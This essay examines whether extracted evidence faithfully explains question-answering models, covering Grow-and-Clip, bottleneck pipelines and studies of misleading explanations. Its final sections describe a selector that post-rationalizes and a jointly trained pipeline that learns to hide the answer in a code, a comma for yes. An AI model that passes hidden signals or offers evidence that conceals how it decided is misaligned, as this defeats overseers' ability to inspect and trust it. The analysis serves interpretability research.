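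Length had little effect on the choice. Removing three words from a text of about 20 raises the conciseness score by less than 0.01, but the two highest total scores differ by 0.043, so nearly all of that gap must come from the neural scores for informativeness and readability.

Chen and colleagues chose the weights by experiment but don't list them, and they mention equal weights only when they describe the human ratings. With equal weights, a text of 18 words could score at most (1 + 1 + 1/18)/3 = 0.685, which is less than the total of 0.7006, so the weight on conciseness in this example must have been below 0.32.

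The distilled text supports the answer less well than it appears to, because neither it nor the source sentence identifies the game as Super Bowl 50. The first module needed only a sentence from which the reader would predict "Denver Broncos", and naming the AFC champion is enough for that. Suppose a system wrongly answered "Denver Broncos" to the same question about Super Bowl 49, in which the New England Patriots represented the AFC. Given the same sentence, Grow-and-Clip would very probably produce the same evidence.

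### Human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and on TriviaQA, which pairs quiz questions with web pages and Wikipedia articles. Eighteen trained readers, nine for each dataset, supplied the answers. Nine graduate students in three groups then rated the distilled evidence from 1 to 5 for informativeness, conciseness and readability.

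The evidence had 78.5% fewer words than the context on SQuAD and 87.2% fewer on TriviaQA. Its average ratings, converted to a scale with a maximum of 1, were all above 0.75. If the ratings were converted by dividing by five, 0.75 corresponds to 3.75. For informativeness, a 3 meant that the evidence was related to the question but the rater couldn't infer the answer from it, and a 4 meant that the rater could partly infer it. Average informativeness was 0.85–0.92 on SQuAD and fell to 0.77 in the worst cases on TriviaQA.

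The ratings warrant some caution. Chen and colleagues drew 3,000 question-and-answer pairs per reader, which makes at least 54,000 pieces of evidence. Even if the three groups divided them up, each student would have rated 18,000, without pay. The researchers also discarded evidence on which the raters disagreed too much, but don't report how much. This may have removed some of the least clear texts.

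Evidence for the readers' own answers received about the same ratings as evidence for the correct answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the correctness of an answer doesn't affect the quality of its evidence. SQuAD is a poor test of this, because the readers answered 84–90% of the questions in its first version correctly, so the two sets of answers were largely the same.

TriviaQA is more informative. The weakest reader correctly answered 47.2% of the questions based on web pages, and the evidence for its answers had an average overall rating of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the correct answers. If the evidence for its right answers also averaged 0.85, the evidence for its wrong answers must have averaged about 0.77. This rough estimate suggests that the algorithm can justify a wrong answer almost as well as a right one.

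### Why accuracy rose, and then fell

In another experiment, every reader became more accurate when it received the distilled evidence instead of the full context. The average share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.1 percentage points on the first version of SQuAD, 3.5 on the second, and 11 to 12 on TriviaQA.

The algorithm built the evidence from the correct answer, so these gains don't show that distillation helps a system answer new questions. It looked for sentences from which a reader would predict that answer, protected the answer's words from clipping, and deleted most of the other words that the reader might have chosen by mistake. Even with this help, the readers failed to give the exact answer to 15–36% of the TriviaQA questions based on web pages.

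Chen and colleagues also tested the realistic case, in which the correct answer is unknown. They distilled evidence using the readers' own predictions and retrained the readers on it. The retrained readers were less accurate than they had been with the full context. For many, the loss was only 2–3% on SQuAD, but it was larger on TriviaQA.

One would expect accuracy to fall. Suppose a reader answers 90% of the questions correctly, and gives the same answer from the distilled evidence 97% of the time. About 87% of the questions would then keep their correct answers. To make up the difference, the reader would have to correct some of its mistakes, but the distilled evidence for those questions supports the wrong answer and may leave out the words needed to find the right one.

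The ablation tests, which remove one part of the algorithm at a time, used evidence from correct answers too. With BERT as the reader on the second version of SQuAD, they gave these results:

| Part removed | Exactly correct answers (%) | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 0.84 |
| Readability score | 82.1 | 0.80 |
| Clipping | 80.5 | 0.77 |
| Informativeness score | 80.2 | 0.77 |
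| Conciseness score | 79.3 | 0.76 |
| Growing | 75.2 | 0.76 |
| Answer-oriented sentences | 72.0 | 0.77 |
| Question-relevant words | 70.2 | 0.74 |

BERT scored 79.0% with the original paragraphs. It scored lower with the distilled evidence when the growing step or either of the first two modules was removed, even though that evidence came from the correct answer. Chen and colleagues write that the answer-oriented sentences matter most for accuracy, but in their results the question-relevant words matter more. This helps traceability, since matching words through a dictionary is the easiest step to check by hand. None of the tests replaced the attention weights with random ones, so it is unclear whether the weights improve the evidence.

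### Deleted words and changed meanings

Chen and colleagues report a failure on the question of who Solomon's mother was in the Bible. A reader correctly answered "Bathsheba", but the distilled evidence lists Solomon's "brothers through Bathsheba, Nathan, Shammua, and Shobab" and then adds "brothers through as many mothers". Chen and colleagues would have preferred a plain statement that Solomon was the child of David and Bathsheba, and they blame the algorithm's lack of knowledge about family relationships.

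They classify this as a readability problem, but it also affects how well the text supports the answer. The text never states that Bathsheba was Solomon's mother, and a reader could take it to mean that his three brothers had three different mothers.

Deleting a word can also reverse a text's meaning while leaving it readable. Suppose a longer edition of the Corvaban leaflet contains the sentence "Patients on Corvaban should not take ibuprofen after surgery". A nurse asks which painkiller patients on Corvaban can take after surgery, and the system wrongly answers "ibuprofen". The clue words are "patients", "Corvaban", "take" and "surgery". If the whole sentence is in the tree after growing, the algorithm can cut only "on", "should", "not" or "after".

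Each cut removes one word, so conciseness is 1/8 in every case. Assume that the RoBERTa reader still predicts "ibuprofen" each time, which makes informativeness 1. With invented but plausible perplexities and equal weights, the totals are:

| Word removed | Remaining text | Perplexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | Patients Corvaban should not take ibuprofen after surgery | 12 | 0.403 |
| "should" | Patients on Corvaban not take ibuprofen after surgery | 9 | 0.412 |
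| "not" | Patients on Corvaban should take ibuprofen after surgery | 5 | 0.442 |
| "after" | Patients on Corvaban should not take ibuprofen surgery | 14 | 0.399 |

The algorithm would cut "not", because no other cut leaves a grammatical sentence. The nurse would then see evidence that recommends the drug, although the leaflet forbids it. The log would record the cut correctly, and every remaining word would have an exact position in the leaflet, even though the leaflet never made the resulting statement.

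Researchers knew about this danger long before Grow-and-Clip. Clarke and Lapata (2008), in *Global Inference for Sentence Compression*, shortened sentences by giving each word a variable δ, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. One of their rules requires "not" to stay whenever the word it modifies stays:

$$\delta_{\text{not}} - \delta_{\text{head}} \geq 0$$

In the leaflet, "take" is a clue word and has to stay, so "not" would stay too. Their own example is a sentence about young people who don't have fathers. Without the rule, it could become a sentence about young people who do. Chen and colleagues don't mention such a rule. Adding one would be easy, but it would also have to cover words such as "never", "unless" and "only".

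*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) calls this error a "polarity flip" and lists it with others such as omissions and scope errors. Current language models also lose important qualifiers when they shorten a text. Man and colleagues wrote cases in which one step of the reasoning holds only under a stated condition, and instructed the models to keep such conditions. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, preserved all the necessary evidence in 71.2% of these cases. Four specialised compressors did so in 1.4% to 19.9%.

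Selecting whole sentences avoids the problem of deleted negations. *EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026), which distils the context before the reader answers, does this to keep the text understandable. Grow-and-Clip could get much of the same protection because it stores the position of every word. An interface could use those positions to highlight the kept words within the full sentence, so the nurse would still see "not".

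### What the recorded steps explain

The claim that "each step is traceable" is therefore largely true of how the algorithm derives the evidence, apart from gaps in the published formulas. Someone with a complete log could trace each word of the evidence back to its place in the context and find the step that kept it.

The log still can't show how the answering model reached its answer. If two of the eighteen readers give the same answer to the same question, they get identical evidence, even if one relied on the leaflet's title and the other on the sentence about the last dose. The evidence can't be faithful to both, but it does show which words let a separate RoBERTa reader reach the same answer.

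Chen and colleagues see an advantage in explaining wrong answers as well as right ones. In their example about Einstein's birthplace, evidence about his move to Berlin reveals the mistake. This works only if readers can still see the mismatch, and the algorithm's scores can hide it.

Suppose the context is "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and moved to Berlin in 1914", and the question asks where he was born. A competent reader predicts "Ulm", but the given answer is "Berlin", so informativeness is 0. The algorithm may cut "in Ulm" because the phrase contains no clue word and no part of the given answer. This leaves "Albert Einstein was born and moved to Berlin in 1914". If the reader now predicts "Berlin", informativeness rises to 1, an increase far too large for changes in the other two scores to offset when the weights are equal. The algorithm would then delete the correct answer because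 doing so makes the reader predict the given one.

A careful user might still notice the word "moved", but related studies give little reason to expect that most would. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers from retrieval-augmented systems, reports that users' trust doesn't always follow the quality of the answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that a model writes after answering to argue that its answer is correct. They showed high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 participants.

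| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The increase from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgements in a hundred, so it may be due to chance. But the explanations didn't help participants catch wrong answers, which the Einstein example suggests they should. The comparison is imperfect because few participants could have solved the problems themselves, while anyone can compare "born" with "moved".

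Participants also judged whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the explanations written after the answer, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the later explanations, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answers. Grow-and-Clip also produces its evidence separately, after the answer is given, and users may well mistake that evidence for an account of how the answer was reached.

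The arguments for and against did best at helping people reject wrong answers. Grow-and-Clip could provide something similar, because it accepts any answer as input. A system could distil evidence for its two most probable answers and show both. For Einstein's birthplace, the user would see a text for "Ulm" next to the one for "Berlin".

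## Pipelines whose reader sees only the selected evidence

Grow-and-Clip derives its evidence from a finished answer, and a bottleneck reverses that order. The selector *s* first reduces the context *c* to evidence *z* for the question *q*, and the reader *r* then produces the answer *y* from the question and the evidence alone:

$$z = s(q, c), \qquad y = r(q, z)$$

The context doesn't appear in the second formula. If the selector passes on the same evidence from two contexts, a reader that always picks the most probable answer will give the same answer for both. Any information from the context that affects the answer must therefore pass through *z*, where a person can read it.

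Suppose the selector picks only the last-dose sentence from the Corvaban leaflet. If the reader answers "three days", it can't have copied the number from the leaflet's title. If a pharmacist changes the sentence to seven days and the selector picks it again, the reader sees no other text from the leaflet that could contradict the correction. The Select & Forget model can't guarantee this, because its selected vectors may contain information from the discarded sentences.

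The reader may still ignore the evidence and answer from memory, and the selector's choice can itself hint at an answer. The evidence also may not support the answer. A selector that passed the whole leaflet to the reader would satisfy both formulas, so the guarantee is more useful when the evidence is short.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Short evidence is useful to a reader only if it contains enough to answer from. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, propose a way to measure this. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each correct output. Two scores compare the probability *m* that a model gives to its original answer with the full context, without the evidence, and with the evidence alone:

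$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(c) - m(c \setminus z), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(c) - m(z)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the answer becomes much less probable when the evidence is removed. The sufficiency score is close to zero if the evidence alone makes the answer as probable as the whole context does, so lower is better, unlike for comprehensiveness.

Suppose an end-to-end model gives "three days" a probability of 0.90 with the whole leaflet. With invented numbers, three possible highlights would score as follows:

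| Highlighted evidence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-dose sentence | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Title and last-dose sentence | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Sentence about restarting | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The last-dose sentence is sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is low because the title repeats the three-day rule. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness.

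DeYoung and colleagues applied both scores to models that read the full text and rank its words by importance. In one dataset, MultiRC, a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a short passage is true. Removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.036 on average, hardly more than the 0.029 for random words. Removing the words chosen by LIME lowered it by 0.213. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of altering the input, much as ContextCite does. Yet the attention ranking agreed slightly better with the human annotations than LIME's did.

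DeYoung and colleagues report neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness for models with a bottleneck, which they regard as inherently faithful provided that the selector and the reader are independent. This is reasonable for sufficiency, since the reader has already produced its answer from the evidence alone, but less so for comprehensiveness. If someone deleted the last-dose sentence from the leaflet, the selector might give the reader the title instead, and the answer would stay the same.

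### Selecting words, selecting sentences and writing summaries

Building such a bottleneck is difficult because most datasets contain correct answers but no labels for the evidence. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a selector and a reader jointly, using only the answers. Because a word is either selected or not, the selection can't be adjusted gradually, as ordinary training requires, so they used trial and error. The results can vary widely from one training run to the next.

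*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by training the parts separately. Its method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary network on the full texts and scores each word by the attention it receives or by how sensitive the prediction is to it. A selector then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the stretch of text with the highest total score. Finally, a new network learns to make the prediction from the selected text alone.

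The pipeline uses the first network's attention only to select text. The final network never sees the rest of the document, however the text is selected. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not attention explains a network's output, which is disputed.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five classification tasks. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, and they come from the best variant of each method:

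| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training (2016 design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Performance fell only slightly except on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words. But Jain and colleagues also asked annotators to judge the proposed answers in MultiRC from the selected text alone. The annotators were right in 69% of 100 cases with the stretches FRESH selected, compared with 65% with random stretches of the same length and 87% with text that people had selected. The network certainly received FRESH's stretches, but people often couldn't tell from them whether the answer was true.

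Jain and colleagues call FRESH "faithful by construction", but acknowledge that it can't show why the selector chose a particular text or how the final network used it. The final network could base its prediction on two words of a long selection, so the evidence available to it may be more than it used.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one network as both selector and reader. It answers the question separately from each sentence of the document, and once with no sentence at all. It then keeps the sentence that gave the most confident answer. During training, the confidence *g<sub>i</sub>* for sentence *i* determines how much the error *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* from that sentence counts:

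$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\tau}}, \qquad L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

The weights add up to 1, so the network can't give every sentence zero weight. It reduces the total loss *L* by giving high weights to sentences that lead to correct answers. The constant τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the best sentence.

On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, this network was right in 90.1% of cases, and an ordinary one with the full document in 90.2%. On MultiRC the figures were 66.8% and 67.7%. The small gap is suspicious, because every MultiRC question is supposed to require several sentences and this network saw only one. The network both judged the answer correctly and picked at least one of the sentences the annotators had marked in only 23.3% of cases. Its bottleneck showed that one sentence, often an irrelevant one, was enough, which an end-to-end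 model with the same accuracy would not have revealed. On film reviews, which tend to contain both praise and criticism, accuracy fell from 90.1% with the full document to 60.6%.

Selecting sentences also removes the text that explains their pronouns. In *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers judged whether evidence was sufficient to answer HotpotQA questions. They found sentences marked by human annotators sufficient in about 70% of cases, and short explanations written by people sufficient in 90%. All the insufficient selections that the researchers inspected contained the answer but depended on the surrounding text.

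The pipeline by Inoue and colleagues gives the reader only a summary written for the question. Its answer F1 was 67.6, compared with 69.4 for a pipeline that copies whole sentences and 64.2 for a reader that received full paragraphs. Restricting what the reader sees can thus improve accuracy by removing distractions. The summaries were about a third as long as the copied sentences. Inoue and colleagues suspect that longer evidence contains more irrelevant cues that help the reader guess. In a sample of 200 questions, 27 of the 151 correct answers from copied sentences rested on insufficient evidence, compared with 17 of the 145 from summaries.

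A generated summary doesn't correspond to an exact passage in the source. In one case, the summary dated two games to 1996, although the source dated one of them to 1987. The bottleneck worked as designed, so the reader received only this false statement, with no link to the source.

### Marking up the text before selecting from it

Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, solve the pronoun problem while keeping the original wording. Their pipeline has three steps:

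1. **Markup.** The model goes through the passage sentence by sentence and adds explanations in square brackets. It turns "the grieving goddess revived Eshmun" into "the grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". It doesn't see the question at this stage, so it can't tailor the additions to an answer.
2. **Masking.** The model receives the question and the marked-up passage, and selects one short stretch of text.
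3. **Answering.** The model receives the question and the selected stretch, without the rest of the passage.

No one had annotated data for the first two steps, so Eisenstein and colleagues had a much larger model, PaLM, generate it. They prompted PaLM to add markup, then to give a supporting sentence and an answer, and then to answer again from that sentence alone. They kept only examples in which both answers roughly matched the correct one, and trained a smaller model, mT5, on these. PaLM is the "untrusted teacher" because it had access to the whole passage when it wrote its first answer, and mT5 is the "honest student" because it has to answer without that access.

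They tested the pipeline on SQuAD and on QuoRef, a dataset whose questions require working out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| System | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end mT5 | 83.2 | 80.4 |
| Pipeline with markup | 82.2 | 68.2 |
| Pipeline without markup | 82.2 | 51.9 |
| PaLM, prompted with the full passage | 73.7 | 57.9 |

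On SQuAD, where one sentence usually contains everything the reader needs, the bottleneck lowered the score by one point. On QuoRef it lowered the score by 28.5 points without markup and 12.2 with it. Most of the remaining errors arose because the selected stretch didn't contain the answer. One question is about the country where Rakoto Frah's troupe won a gold medal. The sentence about the medal doesn't name the country, and no reasonable markup would attach a location to every event in a text. A selector that could combine several stretches might recover some of the lost points.

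The pipeline can also be used to check an end-to-end model's answers. The two gave the same answer to 86.8% of the SQuAD questions, and the end-to-end model was exactly right on 88.0% of these, compared with 51.8% of the rest. On QuoRef they agreed on 74.2% of the questions, and the end-to-end model was exactly right on 88.0% of these and 58.3% of the rest. A system could therefore show only the answers on which both agree, but choosing answers by the end-to-end model's own probability works equally well on SQuAD and better on QuoRef, so this benefit doesn't require a pipeline.

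Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate model to check whether the evidence implied the answer. On QuoRef, it did in 64% of cases for the pipeline, compared with 47% for PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting, which saw the full marked-up passage and wrote out its evidence before answering. On SQuAD, the figures were 81% and 76%. The bottleneck may explain only part of the difference, because the student was also trained on examples selected because their evidence implied the answer, and PaLM wasn't. For more than a third of the QuoRef answers, the evidence given to the reader didn't imply the answer, and the reader often made up the missing details.

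Human raters then judged whether answers to 470 QuoRef questions were correct. Half the answers were correct, and all the systems had given the same answer to each question. Each question received 18 ratings in each of three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with the evidence highlighted, and the passage with highlights and markup. Without highlights, the median time for a set of five questions was 322 seconds. Highlights saved about 21 seconds, and highlights with markup saved about 36, though the difference between the two may be due to chance.

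Accuracy also rose, with log-odds increasing by 0.24 for highlights alone and 0.16 for highlights with markup. A rater who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 79% and 78% of the time, respectively. These gains are modest but statistically significant, and they came in a study where half the answers were wrong. The evidence served as a guide to the full passage, which raters could always see, so the study didn't test whether people can judge an answer from the evidence alone.

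Some of the evidence can't be traced exactly to its source. About 8% of the QuoRef selections weren't exact stretches of the marked-up passage, and in 27% of the passages the model made at least one markup error, such as dropping a full stop or moving original words into brackets. A program could detect both problems by removing the bracketed text and comparing the result with the source.

### When the evidence can't stand alone

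Some questions have no sufficient evidence to select, because the answer depends on common sense that the text doesn't state. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) that pipelines suit such tasks badly. One of their questions asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human-written rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time".

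They compared a pipeline, which writes a rationale and then answers from it, with a joint model that writes both. Both used the language model T5. Two of the datasets are versions of CoS-E, which has questions like the one about the hamburger. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Answer only | Joint model | Pipeline |
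|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, first version | 69.2 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E, second version | 61.8 | 55.6 | 45.5 |
| e-SNLI | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.1 |

On CoS-E, the joint model scored 10 to 11 points above the pipeline but 4 to 6 points below a model that gave no rationale. To rule out poor rationales as the cause of the pipeline's lower score, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the reader rationales written by people. On the second version of CoS-E, a reader with only the rationale and the answer choices scored 68.6%, while one that also had the question scored 80.8%. They conclude that even good rationales are not always sufficient.

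However, their reader never sees the question, unlike the reader in *y* = *r*(*q*, *z*). This matters a great deal for CoS-E, where the question and the choices are the whole input. With no leaflet or article to select from, a bottleneck can hide only the question itself. The results are a good reason not to use a bottleneck for such tasks, but they don't show that it would fail when a nurse asks about a leaflet.

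Their second objection applies more widely. A model that writes a rationale before anyone has chosen an answer must implicitly guess which answer to justify. When they gave the same reader rationales from both systems, it picked the right answer in 62.0% of cases with the joint model's rationales and in 53.5% with the pipeline's. But the joint model writes its answer first, so its rationale can repeat that answer. For the hamburger question, it answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do".

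A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the two are at least associated. They first added random noise to the numerical representation of the input. On the first version of CoS-E, answers and rationales both held up until the noise reached a variance of about 15, and both broke down at about 20. In the second test, they removed the words that most influenced the answer and retrained the model. This made the rationales deteriorate more than removing random words did. Likewise, removing the words that most influenced the rationale made the answers deteriorate more than removing random words did.

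The joint model passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness. They are fairly easy to pass, because any two outputs that depend on the same question will get worse when noise makes the question unreadable. The HotpotQA baseline might well pass them too, even though its answer head doesn't use the selected evidence.

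Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, reached the opposite result about pipelines and joint models. Their task is to predict from an investigator's report whether a death was a suspected overdose. They tried two kinds of evidence: sentences from the report, and standard statements such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene". These are the macro-F1 scores on 927 test reports for two models with eight billion parameters:

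| Input and output of the predicting model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report, predicts | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Reads only the extracted sentences, predicts | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Reads the report and the extracted sentences, predicts | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| Reads the report and the standard statements, predicts | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| Reads the report, writes the statements and the prediction | 0.779 | 0.768 |

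The last two rows compare a pipeline with a joint model on the same kind of evidence. The pipeline was ahead by 0.033 with Llama 3.1 and by 0.008 with Qwen3, though the second difference is too small to mean much. Gupta and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier study's because their pipeline gives the predicting model the full report as well as the evidence.

That choice removes the bottleneck, because the prediction can now depend on anything in the report. The extracted sentences become a kind of annotated reading aid. In one case, they mentioned a cut straw, a loose pill, powder that looked like crushed pills, and the family's denial of drug use. The model wrongly predicted that the death was not an overdose. Gupta and colleagues think it gave too little weight to the evidence at the scene, but because its input included the full report, it could also have relied on something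 outside the extracted sentences.

The same choice gives experts less control over the prediction. Gupta and colleagues present expert correction as an advantage of the pipeline, and expert feedback did raise the sentence extractor's F1 from 0.602 to 0.684. But if an expert deleted a misleading sentence from the extracted evidence, the predicting model could still read it in the report, whereas a bottleneck would hide it from the model.

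The row with only the extracted sentences is the true bottleneck. Compared with reading the report alone, it lowered the score by 0.033 for Llama 3.1 and 0.001 for Qwen3, so for Qwen3 the strict guarantee came with almost no loss. Compared with the best configuration, the losses were 0.051 and 0.066.

### Evidence first, with current language models

Developers can now build such pipelines by prompting a general-purpose model several times, without training a selector. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had Gemini select short stretches of text from several documents, group them by planned sentence, and write each sentence from its group. The selected stretches serve as citations. On questions with long answers, raters found that the citations fully supported 94.4% of the sentences, compared with 87.6% when Gemini cited whole documents as it wrote.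 Checking an answer took 35 seconds instead of 59, but helpfulness ratings were slightly lower, at 4.5 out of 5 instead of 4.7.

In their formula, each new sentence depends only on the earlier sentences and the selected stretches. In practice, the prompt contains the documents with those stretches highlighted, cut off after the last highlight, and details from the surrounding text do get into the answers. When Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that the citations didn't fully support, the details missing from the citations were frequently in the same sentence as a highlight or in a neighbouring one. Passing on only the highlighted text would have prevented this, but might have made the answers less fluent.

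Other recent systems strengthen particular stages. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé and Moreno (2026) restrict which words a model can produce while quoting, so its quotations match the source almost perfectly. They call this property faithfulness, but it is provenance in the sense used here. The restriction increased the share of exactly correct answers but lowered fluency scores. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) split the work into extracting, validating and listing the relevant content. They report that performance eventually levels off, which they attribute to the ambiguity of language.

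A selector can also reason about the question before it extracts evidence. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prompts a model to work out how the passages lead to the answer, then to combine the useful information into a coherent narrative. The software stops the model before it answers. Reasoning first probably makes the evidence more relevant, but the selector may have already chosen an answer when it writes the narrative. The narrative, like the summaries of Inoue and colleagues, also doesn't correspond to an exact location in the source.

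Few recent studies compare a strict bottleneck with the same model reading everything, so it is unclear whether the loss of accuracy has shrunk. *LLMQuoter* (2025) reports large gains from replacing the full context with quotations. Accuracy rose from 24.4% to 62.2% for a Llama model with one billion parameters, from 57.7% to 83.0% for one with three billion, and from 75.8% to 88.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These gains came from using the reference quotations, so they show what a perfect selector could achieve. They were also smaller for better readers. Today's best models are far better at finding the relevant sentence in a long text, so a selector would probably help them less, while its mistakes would harm them just as much.

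The overdose study is the most direct recent comparison that uses a real selector, and its losses of 0.001 and 0.033 are in the same range as the one-point loss on SQuAD in 2022. The size of the loss seems to depend less on the year than on whether a short text can contain everything needed to answer the question. No one appears to have repeated the QuoRef test, where the loss was largest, with a current model.

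Even perfect evidence selection doesn't ensure a correct answer. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes tests of locally run models that answer questions about scientific documents. Cutting the evidence to two relevant sentences let the open model Apertus give the right categories and values for one question. For another, about the separation and velocity of two black holes, the models didn't consistently answer correctly when given minimal evidence. The reader also has to detect when the evidence is insufficient, and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that most of 39 models tend to answer even when it is.

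## Where the guarantee of a pipeline fails

A bottleneck guarantees that the reader receives only the question and the selected evidence. Even when the bottleneck works as designed, the evidence may not explain the answer, and correcting the evidence may not correct the answer.

### A selector nobody understands

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that a bottleneck explains nothing by itself if both of its stages are flexible neural networks. They start with an absurd pipeline and make it look respectable step by step:

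1. Train an ordinary black-box classifier to judge from a whole review whether it is positive.
2. Add a selector that passes on the first word of the review if the classifier says "positive", and the first two words if it says "negative".
3. Train a second classifier to recover the judgement from the selected words. It only has to count them. The pipeline can be as accurate as the black box, but its evidence explains nothing.
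4. Change the selector so that it passes on the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the black box's judgement. The evidence now looks sensible, but the black box still makes the decision.
5. Train a single network to imitate the black box and the selector together. The result looks like any other selector followed by a reader.

The last premise from Zheng and colleagues is that a flexible selector could learn to behave like this without anyone intending it. With the Corvaban leaflet, a selector might derive "three days" from the title and then pick the last-dose sentence because it will lead the reader to output "three days". This would be post-rationalization inside the pipeline. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting evidence from a selector one doesn't understand is no better than accepting an end-to-end model's answer at face value. They compare such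 evidence to the vector in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier, which also condenses the input but is rarely treated as an explanation.

They also tested two selectors on sentences from film reviews, replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". When the predicted sentiment stayed the same, the selected words still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten of a model's selections and tried to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they make hidden decisions, because a selector choosing between two equally useful words could be just as erratic.

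A pipeline shows what text its reader saw, which defenders can argue is still valuable. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this advantage "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected text contributed nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the reader but not for the whole system, because unselected text can still influence the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and passes "disappointed" to the reader. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the final prediction, even though the reader never sees either word.

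The reply is stronger if it claims only that people can read and replace a sentence, which they can't do with a vector. If the system wrongly answers "two days", a developer can see whether the selector passed on the wrong sentence, the one about restarting the drug, or the reader misread the right one, about the last dose. The nurse can check whether the sentence supports the answer, however the selector found it. But neither can tell from the evidence what the selector left out. If a longer leaflet contained an exception for patients with kidney disease and the selector dropped it, the evidence would still look complete.

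### A comma for yes and a full stop for no

The selection can also carry the answer in a code. Suppose a pipeline answers yes-or-no questions about leaflets, and "yes" is correct for half of them. The selector can pass only one symbol to the reader, and developers train the two together to give correct answers. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a comma for 60% of the "yes" questions and 40% of the "no" questions, and a full stop for the rest. When the reader receives a comma, its best estimate of the probability of "yes" is therefore 0.6.

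This small imbalance now reinforces itself. For a "yes" question, a comma leads to a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and a full stop to a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92, so training pushes the selector towards commas. That makes commas a better sign of "yes", and training pushes the reader to rely on them more:

| Questions where the symbol matches the answer | Reader's probability for the matching answer | Average loss |
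|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The selector has to work out the answer itself to follow the code, and it can do this because it reads the whole leaflet. The finished pipeline may be very accurate while giving a comma as its evidence for every "yes".

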